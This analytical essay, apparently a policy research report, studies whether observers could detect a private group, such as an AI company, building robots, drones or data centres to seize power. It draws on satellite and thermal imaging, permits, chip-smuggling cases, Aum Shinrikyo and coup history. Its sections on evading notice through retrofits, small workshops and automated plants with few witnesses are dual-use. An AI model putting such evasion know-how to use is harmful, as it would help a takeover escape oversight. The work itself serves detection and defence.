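Epoch AI estimates from the cooling that four buildings, three of them running, have a capacity of 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Estimates based on the campus substation and the backup generators are roughly similar, at 304 MW and 230 MW. Epoch AI then adjusts for empty racks using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the wider district, which reduces the 286 MW to about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW it expects when all four buildings are running. The three running buildings had an estimated 105,000 chips of one Huawei type and 8,000 of an older one, with 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

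Epoch AI could not see the occupancy rate in satellite images, and a substantial error in that rate would change the result as much as miscounting a row of fans. Who uses a building can be even less certain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another large site in Inner Mongolia as only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. That site has an estimated 221 MW of computing equipment in operation.

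### Hot turbines in Memphis

The dispute over xAI's gas turbines shows what thermal images can add. xAI began installing the turbines at Colossus 1 around June 2024, and residents noticed them before any published image showed them. In August the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines and later represented groups suing xAI, asked the county for the turbines' permits and learned that there were none. The first detailed count came eight months later, when the center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reported that photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, as much as a nearby public power plant.

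The mayor of Memphis then said xAI had told him that only 15 turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center flew over the site again, this time with a thermal camera, and found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat, as it reports in *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*. An ordinary photograph could not have settled this, because idle and running turbines look much the same.

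xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the centre threatened to sue, and the county approved 15 permanent ones in July 2025, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. But the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, which gives the company's side, attributes the removal to a new substation that had begun supplying 150 MW from the grid. About half the running turbines were to stay until a second substation opened that autumn. The images and the legal threat may therefore have speeded up a removal that xAI already planned. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 2025, within the permitted number.

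Much the same happened across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had put the turbines for Colossus 2. Neighbours complained of noise in November 2025, the first public sign that the turbines were running. In late January 2026 a journalist flew a thermal drone over the site and found 15 unpermitted turbines at work, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. The state's regulators did not deny it and repeated that turbines on trailers needed no permit. The thermal images proved that the turbines were running, but by then the dispute was about whether they needed permits.

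Gas turbines are also unusually easy to spot in thermal images because they stand outdoors and give off very hot exhaust. A robot assembly plant would probably look little warmer than a warehouse. Both sets of images came from low-flying aircraft over sites that people already suspected. A satellite pixel 3.5 metres wide may be small enough to separate one large turbine from the next, but not to pick out much smaller equipment.

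### What hidden nuclear sites teach

Governments have been looking for each other's secret nuclear plants since the 1950s, so these plants provide the longest record of how long secret construction goes undetected. Three cases from this century are well documented, though the intelligence agencies involved have released only part of what they knew.

| Site | Work began | Outsiders noticed the site | Public disclosure |
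|---|---|---|---|
| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | 2001 | 2005 | April 2008 |
| Natanz, Iran (uranium enrichment) | about 2001 | by 2002 | August 2002 |
| Fordow, Iran (uranium enrichment) | between 2002 and 2004, then again from 2006 | several years before 2009 | September 2009 |

American officials said in 2008 that human and other intelligence about a joint project between Syria and North Korea had led them to search eastern Syria in 2005. Satellite images then revealed a large, unexplained building in a remote valley at Al Kibar, and older images showed that work on it had started about four years earlier, in 2001. Syria had put plain walls and a roof around the reactor, so analysts still could not tell what the building was. Photographs taken inside it showed that it was a reactor in 2007, two years after the search, and Israel bombed it that September.

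An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the nuclear site at Natanz at a press conference in August 2002, before any satellite images of it had been published. An American research institute published commercial images of the site that December. American intelligence had reportedly been watching it since before the press conference.

Fordow is inside a mountain near the city of Qom. When the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, American officials said they had watched it for several years. They had waited to reveal it partly because a tunnel at an early stage of construction could have many uses. They have not said publicly whether an image or a person first drew their attention to it.

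These cases may overstate how long a large building can go unnoticed today. In 2001 very few commercial satellites could take sharp images. Several companies now sell them, and new free images are available every few days. Better cameras would have done less to shorten the two years it took to identify Al Kibar, because the evidence was under a roof. The record includes only sites that somebody found, so it does not show how many others remain hidden. Unlike a private group, a state can close the land and airspace around a site, but a private group may find it easier to give a lawful reason for its building.

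### A lawful robot factory

An observer would probably learn about a large new robot factory within weeks. Its owner would need permits and would usually announce it, and satellite images would show the land being cleared and the steel frame and roof going up. Once the roof was on, the images would not show much more. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is likely to be a warehouse, and a robot factory would look much the same.

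A robot factory also has nothing outside that reveals its output the way cooling equipment does at a data centre. An observer could measure the floor area, but this would leave the output very uncertain, because Denain and Rivière assume an output per square foot about 40 times what RoboFab achieves at the lower end of its present range. Epoch AI's estimates of a data centre's power are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4. Counting lorries or night-shift workers' cars might narrow the range for a factory, if the observer could afford frequent, sharp images.

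Even an exact count would not reveal the purpose. A look inside was enough at Al Kibar, because a reactor of that kind has few uses, but it would not be enough at a robot factory, because the owner could change the robots' software later. The evidence would become clearer if the group armed the robots, since factories and stores for explosives usually have earth banks and wide gaps between buildings, which trained analysts recognise. But the robots would already exist by then, so an observer who waited for proof of intent would lose most of the warning that the construction had given.

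Converting an old plant leaves fewer signs than building a new one. The site is already cleared and the building is already up, so a series of images might show only new equipment outside, a larger substation or a car park that fills up again. Retrofitting is also the faster way to start production, so an observer would have less time to notice these changes.

### Small workshops

Small workshops in existing buildings are the hardest to see. A drone workshop needs benches, ordinary mains power and a delivery van, and from above it looks like any other unit on an industrial estate. Small data centres in existing commercial buildings may also lack the visible features of large ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Spreading production over many such sites leaves no large project that would prompt somebody to buy images.

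Ukraine's drone makers roughly doubled their output between 2024 and 2025, even though Russia has reconnaissance satellites and had strong reasons to find their workshops. This is only weak evidence that the workshops are hard to detect, because Russia may have located many of them and lacked the missiles to hit them all.

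## What permits, trade records and witnesses reveal

A drone workshop that looks ordinary from above still buys motors, uses electricity and, for now, employs people. Its suppliers, utility and staff know something about it, and some of that information ends up in public records. Records can also show things that an image can't, such as who owns a site and how large it will become, but they usually list equipment and quantities, with little information about purpose.

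### The records a large project leaves

The table lists the main records, roughly in order of appearance.

| Record | When it appears | Who can read it in the United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land deed | When the group buys the site | Anyone, at the county office | Anyone in England and Wales, for a small fee; in Germany, only people with a legitimate interest |
| Application for grid power | Often years before the site needs it | Usually only the utility and its regulator | Practice varies, and lists of large customers are rarely public |
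| Zoning change or building permit | Before construction | Anyone, though some local governments put little online | English councils publish planning applications |
| Air permit | Before polluting equipment runs, if the owner follows the rules | Anyone, usually through a state agency | EU countries publish permits for large plants |
| Company filings | From the company's founding, then every year or quarter | Anyone, for listed companies; private ones disclose little | Britain publishes private companies' accounts too |
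| Export licence | Before controlled goods leave a country | Officials | Britain publishes totals without naming the exporters |
| Customs entry | When parts and machines arrive | Officials, though private firms sell data on sea cargo | Private firms sell detailed records from some Asian countries |
| Job advertisement | Usually a few months before opening | Anyone | Anyone |

An application for a large electricity supply would be one of the earliest warnings, but outsiders can seldom see it. The energy data firm Cleanview tracks more than 10,000 planned American power projects, many of them through public lists. Its *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that no such list exists for data centres. Like a data centre, a robot factory would be an electricity customer, so it would be missing from the lists too.

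### Data centres found through generator permits

Nearly every large data centre has backup diesel generators, which normally need an air permit. The permit lists the number of generators and the power of each. Applications often include blueprints, an address, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name, according to Epoch AI.

Cleanview used these permits to find planned data centres. Three people spent most of a summer reading hundreds of files from Virginia, Texas and California, and found more than 500 projects. Many developers use holding companies for as long as possible, as Meta did with one called Wildcat LLC, but the files still reveal a lot. Texas had 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center. One find often led to others, because a developer's website might list 20 more projects, and local reporters had covered the county meetings where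 developers asked for zoning changes. Cleanview sells the data, so it has a reason to advertise its success, but anyone can check the public files.

Comparing permits with images helps correct errors in both, because a permit describes a plan that may change, while an image shows what workers have installed. Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of each building at Abilene. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they use, so counting only the generators can understate a site's size.

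Regulators don't always notify the public about permits, even when the records are open. In *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*, Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, criticises Virginia for issuing generator permits with almost no public notice. At Abilene, the developers built ten gas turbines and 62 diesel generators under minor permits, a type more often used by dry cleaners and car repair shops, The Texas Tribune reports. These permits avoid extensive environmental review. At least 38 Texas data centres have received them since 2024, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*.

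A missing permit can be evidence once someone has seen the machines, as with the Memphis turbines. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* also describes a partly built site in Vineland, New Jersey, where a thermal drone showed dozens of gas generators running without permits.

Permits also record only what the law requires. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) covers 14 large Amazon data centres along a 30-mile stretch of the Columbia River in Oregon. Their permits limit pollution from routine maintenance, which runs the generators for about 12 hours a year, but don't list how much a site could pollute. A permit for a robot factory would similarly cover paint fumes or wiring, not what the robots were for. A plant that only assembled robots might not need an air permit, so the method that worked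 best for data centres could miss it.

### Tracing AI chips through trade records

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and researchers have tried to trace the chips that get there anyway. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, as part of much larger contracts.

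C4ADS says this almost certainly understates the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents name. In June 2026 Malaysian officials opened a shipment of 72 servers declared as computer parts and found AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). That shipment was worth nearly as much as all 50 that C4ADS had found, which suggests that the undercount is large.

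A country's records also don't show where goods go after they reach another country. Fortune (2025) reported that when Singapore investigated servers that had gone to Malaysia in 2025, it had to ask Malaysia and the United States where the servers ended up.

A lawful build-out would be easier to trace in one respect, because its owner would have no reason to mislabel the parts. But customs codes group robot reducers with many other gears and gearboxes, so an observer would need the importer's name and some idea of what it usually buys. It can also be hard to tell who controls the importer. C4ADS examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other importer in Southeast Asia, and could conclude only that its ultimate owners "may" have ties to China.

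### How long smuggling ran before it became public

The enforcement cases of 2025 and 2026 show how long a hidden trade in expensive hardware can last. Only the Texas case in the table has led to guilty pleas.

| Case | Period of the trade | Authorities made it public | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | 14 months |
| Kelly, Zheng and English | Allegedly from May 2023 | March 2026 | 34 months |
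| Co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker | Allegedly under way by late 2024 | March 2026 | at least 15 months |

In the Texas case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, a businessman named Alan Hsu and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that prosecutors estimate about $50 million in chips reached China. The $160 million total is nearly four times the value that C4ADS traced in three years. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked in The Wire China how many more schemes like it there are.

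These periods overstate how long the authorities knew nothing, because investigators often watch a suspect before making an arrest. In a Florida case, prosecutors say that 400 chips went to China over about three months, but law enforcement stopped two other shipments (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). A lawyer told Gerut that most export investigations take years. The government has requested funding to double the export-control workforce, which might shorten investigations.

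### Suppliers and staff as witnesses

Some suppliers refuse suspicious orders. In October 2023 the three men in the second case allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, using false papers that named buyers in Thailand. The supplier's routine compliance checks stopped the purchase about two and a half years before the arrests. A later order for 500 servers also failed.

Other warnings had less effect. The indictment of Supermicro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, alleges that the company's compliance staff began an audit in late 2024 but the orders continued. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive sent Liaw news of smuggling arrests and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally," and that Liaw reassured him and kept asking about orders. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

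Many people can handle a suspicious cargo without exposing it. Prosecutors allege that workers in several American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The Justice Department credits no whistleblower in its account of Gatekeeper, though investigators may keep such sources secret.

A worker at a lawful factory would have even less to report. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who disclose a breach of the law or a danger to safety. California's 2025 law on advanced AI also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk, but only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. It probably wouldn't protect an electrician who reported that a robot factory seemed suspiciously large.

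### Aum Shinrikyo's compound

The closest historical case of a private group building secret weapons facilities is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 1995) reports that it had more than $1 billion in assets and recruited scientists. The group made the nerve agent sarin at a compound near Mount Fuji and used it in several attacks, including two mass attacks.

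Neighbours objected to Aum long before the police acted. Watanabe's *Reactions to the Aum Affair* (1997) describes how the group bought large areas of land in two villages, Kamikuishiki and Namino, in 1990. Residents protested, and both villages at some point refused to register followers as residents. Police arrested several of Aum's leaders over the Namino purchase, and the village eventually paid the group 920 million yen to leave. Its members then gathered in Kamikuishiki, so the response moved the risk without reducing it. Another protest began near a factory in Tomizawa that later turned out to have made machine guns.

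| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1989 | Tokyo's government recognises Aum as a religious corporation |
| November 1989 | A lawyer for followers' parents disappears with his wife and son |
| November 1993 | Aum begins work on a sarin plant in Kamikuishiki |
| 27 June 1994 | A sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto kills eight people |
| By early August 1994 | Police know that an Aum affiliate has bought chemicals that could be used to make sarin |
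| End of September 1994 | National police learn of a complaint about fumes near the compound |
| 16 November 1994 | A police laboratory reports sarin residue in soil from the site |
| 15 December 1994 | Senior officials decide that a search would be premature |
| 17 March 1995 | Police effectively settle on 22 March for the search |
| 20 March 1995 | Aum releases sarin on five Tokyo underground trains |
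| 22 March 1995 | Police search the compound |

The Tokyo subway attack came 16 months after work on the plant began and four months after the laboratory report. It killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025). The plant's dates come from Japan's Ministry of Justice, and the Matsumoto death toll comes from the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*.

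Several things protected Aum in its early years. Tokyo's government had received complaints before it recognised the group, but Watanabe found that the law gave the government no grounds to refuse. Some lawyers and scholars thought the villages were violating followers' rights, and favourable television coverage in 1991 improved the group's reputation. Aum also brought more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of its recognition (Schreiber, 2026, *Could the Aum Supreme Truth’s deadly attack on the Tokyo subway*). Takashi Kakimi, who took charge of the National Police Agency's criminal bureau in September 1993, told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not then consider the group dangerous.

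The last four months are harder to explain, because the police already had physical evidence. *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's 2025 book, gives several reasons. Only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction, and the national agency wanted Tokyo's investigators to join them, but Tokyo had no case of its own. Officials also feared for officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency. Tokyo's police joined only after Aum abducted a man there on 28 February.

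Japan also had no law specifically against making sarin until April 1995. The police planned their search around cases of people the group had confined. Kakimi told the Asahi Shimbun that they did not have enough evidence for arrests. He also said they could have searched sooner because they suspected sarin was there, and blamed their "indecision".

The arrests after the attack support his second explanation. The Los Angeles Times article *Police at First Overlooked Obvious Clues* (2001) reports that police arrested followers for trespassing, running red lights and, in one case, failing to return a library book. More than 300 were in custody by early May. Once the police were determined to act, they quickly found legal grounds, though Watanabe thinks they probably violated some followers' rights.

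The delay also gave the group time to react. A magazine reported on 16 March that a major raid was coming, and according to Kakimi's book, six followers worked for Tokyo's police. Investigators believe Aum attacked the underground to divert them from the search.

The police would probably move faster today, since any force that found a nerve agent would remember this case. But the evidence against Aum was much stronger than an observer could expect to find against a private group with an ordinary factory, because Aum had already killed people and its plant had contaminated the soil around it.

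### Whether automation would remove witnesses

Aum offers a partial test of Forethought's claim that a project without human staff would be harder to expose. The group's live-in followers had given up their possessions and cut ties with their families, so they were about as unlikely to talk as human workers can be. Even so, a follower tipped off the police about the missing lawyer, and from autumn 1994 somebody who seemed to know the group from inside sent journalists anonymous letters linking it to Matsumoto.

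Robots would have removed those sources, but the police would still have had the neighbours who smelled fumes, the companies that sold the chemicals and the former landowner who sued over a purchase through a dummy company. The police built most of their case against the plant from this kind of outside evidence.

An automated robot factory would still have to deal with a utility, makers of reducers and motors, delivery firms, banks, and officials who inspect buildings and collect taxes. The first such factory would also need a large construction crew, as Abilene did, unless robots could already build it. If suppliers and utilities automated too, fewer people would handle each order, but the owners of those companies could have AI check every order for unusual patterns. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to search permit databases, so AI would help observers as well.

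Automation would mainly remove the people who know what the goods are for. A gearbox maker knows how many gearboxes it has sold, and a utility knows how much power a plant uses, but neither would know what orders the robots will receive. Some engineers at a factory with a human workforce would have to know, but at an automated one only a few executives might, so observers would have to judge the plant by what it could produce, as Forethought recommends.

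### From detection to response

Suppose an observer finds a large, automated and legal factory whose output makes no commercial sense. Several American authorities could look into it, but each has its own conditions for acting.

| Authority | What it can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Local planning body | Refuse a new building or change of use | An application, before construction |
| Environmental agency | Fine the owner or seek a court order | A breach of pollution rules |
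| Antitrust agencies | Challenge a takeover or sue a monopolist | Harm to competition |
| Commerce Department | Block exports, or require firms to answer surveys about defence-related industry | A foreign buyer, or a link to national defence |
| Regulators of arms and explosives | Refuse or revoke licences, and seize illegal weapons | Weapons or explosives |
| Police and FBI | Search and arrest | Evidence of a crime |
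| Congress | Hold hearings or pass a new law | A majority, and time |

None of them can stop a lawful factory just because its owner might misuse what it makes. The Commerce Department's surveys come closest to filling the gap, since a firm must answer them even if nobody has accused it of an offence. But the surveys only collect information, and a different authority would have to act on it.

Malaysia faced a milder version of this problem in 2025. Chinese engineers had reportedly brought in data on hard drives to train AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. The trade ministry said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune (2025). The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* later reported that the ministry had found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips. Malaysia's inquiry was about illicit trade, whereas American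 officials might have worried about the training itself.

A government could close the gap by giving an agency the right to inspect very large automated factories even when it suspects no crime. The critics who defended Aum's rights were right that officials can turn a broad power against people they merely dislike, and that risk applies here too. A head of state who wanted to seize power could also use the inspections against rivals, so the agency would need some independence from the government.

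Officials would still have little time. Japan's police took 126 days to go from the laboratory report to the search, and Tesla's retrofit at Fremont took about five and a half months. If somebody recognised the danger on the day the old line stopped, and officials moved as fast as Japan's police, they would enter the plant about six weeks before it made its first robot. If they moved at the pace of the chip-smuggling cases, they would arrive after the plant had been producing robots for months or years.

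## Owning force or commanding it: coups and private armies

Armed forces already have far more weapons than a company could make in several years, and people who seize power by force have mostly used those weapons. The time it takes to build physical assets therefore matters for a coup only if the plotters need assets of their own. An agency that could inspect large factories would also miss a group that never built one.

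There are three plausible views of what a group needs to take and keep power. It may need to own its force, like the chief executive in Forethought's scenario, whose robots build his drones. It may only need to command other people's forces. Or command may be enough to seize power, but the new rulers may need their own production to keep it despite strikes, sabotage and foreign pressure. The evidence comes from research on coups and from a few cases in which a company or a private commander controlled something that an army needed.

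### What the coup data count

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the country's leader. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists, checked the doubtful events against news archives and found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

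| Region | Attempts, 1950 to 2010 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Later counts give similar rates. *Coups and regimes*, which uses a newer version of the same data, counts 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate list covering 1945 to early 2026, has 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%. Counting the 281 conspiracies it also lists as failures would lower the rate to 41%. Powell and Thyne's totals will change again, because they have tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions.

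These rates do not mean that any group of plotters would have an even chance, because people who expect to lose usually don't try. Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. Attempts are also rare. *Coups and regimes* compares the 491 attempts with more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of about 4%.

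The data are a poor test of private force because the definition of a coup excludes it. Powell and Thyne count only plots from within the state, and Naunihal Singh's large dataset explicitly leaves out mercenary attacks, as Anderson (2016) notes in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*. Powell and Thyne's list of rejected events offers a partial check. Of the roughly 810 alleged coups they rejected, only 18 were the work of foreign governments or mercenaries. That suggests outsiders rarely try, though some of the 14 earlier lists had already dropped such cases. Another 52 rejected events were seizures of extra power by leaders already in office, so the data are also a poor guide to an AI-enabled coup by a head of state.

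### Expectations and firepower

To learn why some coups succeed and others fail, Singh interviewed officers from both sides of several coups in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach's 2017 review of Singh's book, reports that most of the officers said their politics had little to do with their choice. They said they backed the side they thought would win, to protect themselves and their soldiers. Earlier writers had treated a coup as a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or as an election among officers, won by the more popular side.

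A coup is what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Suppose ten army units are stationed in a capital and a coup succeeds if at least six of them join it. A commander who only wants to be on the winning side will join if he expects at least five others to join. With the same weapons, the coup succeeds if all ten commanders expect the rest to join and fails if they all expect the rest to stay loyal.

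The generals and officials who tried to take power in the Soviet Union in August 1991 had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the idea that the plotters were old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and they cancelled their attack on the parliament at the last moment. In Turkey in 1962, Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in the capital, according to Hale's *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* (2018). The chief of staff and most of the army opposed him, and he backed down to avoid a civil war.

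Rank matters in a coup because other officers take a general's claim to be in charge more seriously. In Singh's worldwide data for 1950 to 2000, as cited by Hale, almost 70% of coups led by the top ranks succeeded, compared with just over 40% of those led by majors and colonels and under 30% of those led by lower ranks. The data does not cover chief executives, who have no military rank, but the trend is discouraging for anyone outside the army.

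Orbach accepts most of this theory but thinks Singh underrates beliefs and civilians. In July 1944 the officers who tried to overthrow Hitler told colleagues that the whole army was with them. Once it was clear Hitler had survived, few believed them, because both sides assumed soldiers would not abandon him while he lived. In Japan in 1936 a rebellion of more than a thousand soldiers collapsed after the emperor, whom the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to suppress it. In Turkey in 2016 rebels seized a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public by mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach also points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

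Even with these objections, the research weakens the case for judging a group's power by counting its weapons. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that strong coup-makers need little violence, and that bloodshed usually means their position is weak. A private drone fleet might matter mostly because it could convince officers that resistance was hopeless. Otherwise, it would have to defeat the armed forces in a war, which would take far more hardware than a coup.

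### Private armies

The English East India Company, a trading firm with a royal charter, had the largest private army on record. By 1803 it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. It recruited and paid them and owned their forts and arsenals. But it conquered its first large territory, Bengal, with a much smaller force. At Plassey in 1757, the company's commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 men against some 50,000. He won largely because Mir Jafar, who led much of the opposing army, had secretly agreed to stand aside in return for the throne.

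Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and those taxes paid for much of its later expansion. The company therefore built its huge army after gaining a state's power to tax. It still depended on Parliament, which could change its charter. When the company needed a government loan of £1.4 million in 1773, Parliament attached new controls, and in 1784 it put the company's political decisions under a government board. In 1857 much of the company's Bengal army mutinied, and the following year Parliament transferred the company's territory and troops to the Crown.

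Smaller private forces have taken only very small states. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa with some 300,000 people, and overthrew the president with about 50 men. He then dominated the presidential guard for eleven years, largely with South African money. When he seized the islands again in 1995, French troops arrived about a week later and he surrendered. In 2004 another group planned to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea, but buying arms exposed the plan, and police in Zimbabwe arrested some 70 men whose plane had landed to collect the weapons from the state arms company.

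Russia's Wagner Group came closer to threatening a major power. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, controlled an experienced force with its own commanders, and its fighters seem to have been loyal to him. But the state supplied nearly everything else. President Vladimir Putin said after the mutiny that the government had paid Wagner's fighters about 86 billion roubles, or roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. The armed forces also provided Wagner's ammunition and heavy weapons. Factions in the regular forces withheld ammunition before the mutiny, according to USI of India, a military think tank in Delhi.

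The Defence Ministry then tried to take over Wagner, with the Kremlin's support, according to Control Risks' *Wagner mutiny exposes the fragility of political stability in Russia*. On 23 June 2023 Prigozhin ordered 25,000 troops to march on Moscow, according to The Conversation's *Putin seriously weakened by Wagner Group mutiny*. The number who drove north was probably much smaller. They got within 200 km of the capital. Earlier that day they had taken the southern city of Rostov-on-Don without firing a shot, according to The Conversation's *Wagner's mutiny punctured Putin's strongman image and exposed cracks in his rule*.

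Few regular units fought Wagner on the way, but none of any size joined it, which fits Singh's account of officers waiting to see who would win. The president of Belarus brokered a deal, and Prigozhin called off the march in less than a day. He agreed to go to Belarus, and the Kremlin promised to drop the charges. Wagner handed over its heavy weapons within weeks, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that he wanted only to renegotiate his contract, not to topple the government. If so, the mutiny is weaker evidence of whether such a force could take Moscow. It still shows that a state can cut off ammunition and pay to a private army that depends on it, and that doing so can provoke a revolt.

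The Russian state removed Wagner's private owner and moved much of the group's work in Africa to the Africa Corps, a force under the Defence Ministry.

### Starlink and the power to refuse

A company can have power over an army without having any soldiers. Ukraine began using Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its troops came to rely on Starlink for communications and for flying drones. Ukraine, allied governments and donors paid for most of the terminals and subscriptions, while SpaceX owned the satellites and controlled where the terminals worked.

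In September 2022 Ukrainian officials asked for Starlink coverage near Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Musk refused, and the attack failed. A month later SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for part of the service, though Musk soon reversed the decision. In June 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine. When the network failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, Ukrainian commanders reported losing connections along the whole front. In early 2026 SpaceX blocked terminals that Russian troops had been using without permission.

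SpaceX could therefore block some of either army's operations, but it could not order a Ukrainian brigade to advance. Even its power to block was limited, because SpaceX needs American licences to launch and operate its satellites, and the US government is among its largest customers. In a domestic crisis, though, the power to block communications could matter more than it did in Ukraine, because officers choose sides based on what they hear.

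| Case | What the private party controlled | Who could cut it off | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Soldiers, forts, arsenals and, from 1765, Bengal's taxes | Parliament, and its own soldiers | Mutiny in 1857, and transfer to the Crown in 1858 |
| Denard in the Comoros | Some 50 men, later the presidential guard | South Africa, which paid, and France | Left in 1989, and surrendered to French troops in 1995 |
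| Wagner | Fighters and their commanders | The Defence Ministry, through pay and ammunition | March called off, heavy weapons returned |
| Starlink in Ukraine | Satellites and network settings | The US government, through licences and contracts | Ukraine still relied on it in early 2026 |

### Whether a group must own its force

Seizing power by force does not always require owning the weapons. General Abdourahamane Tiani had commanded Niger's presidential guard for twelve years when he overthrew the president in July 2023, and the state owned the guard's weapons. The guard has since received the best equipment, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*.

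The claim is stronger for people outside the state. A chief executive has no guard to command, so an AI company would have to build or buy a force, persuade officers to join it, or control something the armed forces depend on. Private armies have not done well alone. The East India Company needed Mir Jafar's cooperation and then Bengal's taxes, and Wagner needed its opponent's ammunition. Forethought's fictional company would avoid that weakness by making its own weapons, so its need for a large industrial base is very important to the scenario.

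### Whether command is enough

About half of those who tried to seize power by commanding troops succeeded, and nearly all of them were insiders. Such attempts fail when other units refuse to go along. From about one in the morning on 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace, the airport and state television, which went off air for over an hour, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes*. They also held an air base, which the presidential guard retook by early evening with help from the Africa Corps, which had its headquarters there and used drones in the fighting.

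The failed coup in Niger was the most serious challenge to Tiani since he took power, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*. The rebels were mostly young soldiers from the front line, so their failure fits Singh's figures for low-ranking coup-makers. Tiani survived partly because of a foreign force that he did not own or fully command.

An AI company could try to use its position as a military supplier to gain command of armed force. Today that would give it something like Starlink's veto, because soldiers still decide whether to carry out an order. If machines did the fighting and the company controlled how they behaved, being the supplier could amount to having command.

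### Keeping power after seizing it

One very good case supports the argument that new rulers need production of their own. In March 1920 a naval brigade of about 5,000 men marched into Berlin and installed a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, as head of government. The army's commanders refused to fire on the brigade, and the elected government fled. But a general strike stopped the trains and cut off gas, water and electricity in much of the city, and officials ignored Kapp's orders. The brigade could not run the city itself, and Kapp gave up after four days.

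By contrast, Niger's military regime outlasted sanctions without owning much industry. After the 2023 coup, neighbouring countries closed their borders and froze Niger's assets, and Nigeria cut off a supply that provided most of Niger's electricity. Most of the sanctions ended after about seven months. Recent African juntas have generally stayed in power. Yekple and Mitkov (2026) report in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* that between 2002 and 2020 coup leaders handed over power after a median of 22 days. But none of the coups from 2020 to 2025 has led to a return to civilian rule. Leaders in Chad and Gabon have held elections, but only to confirm their own positions.

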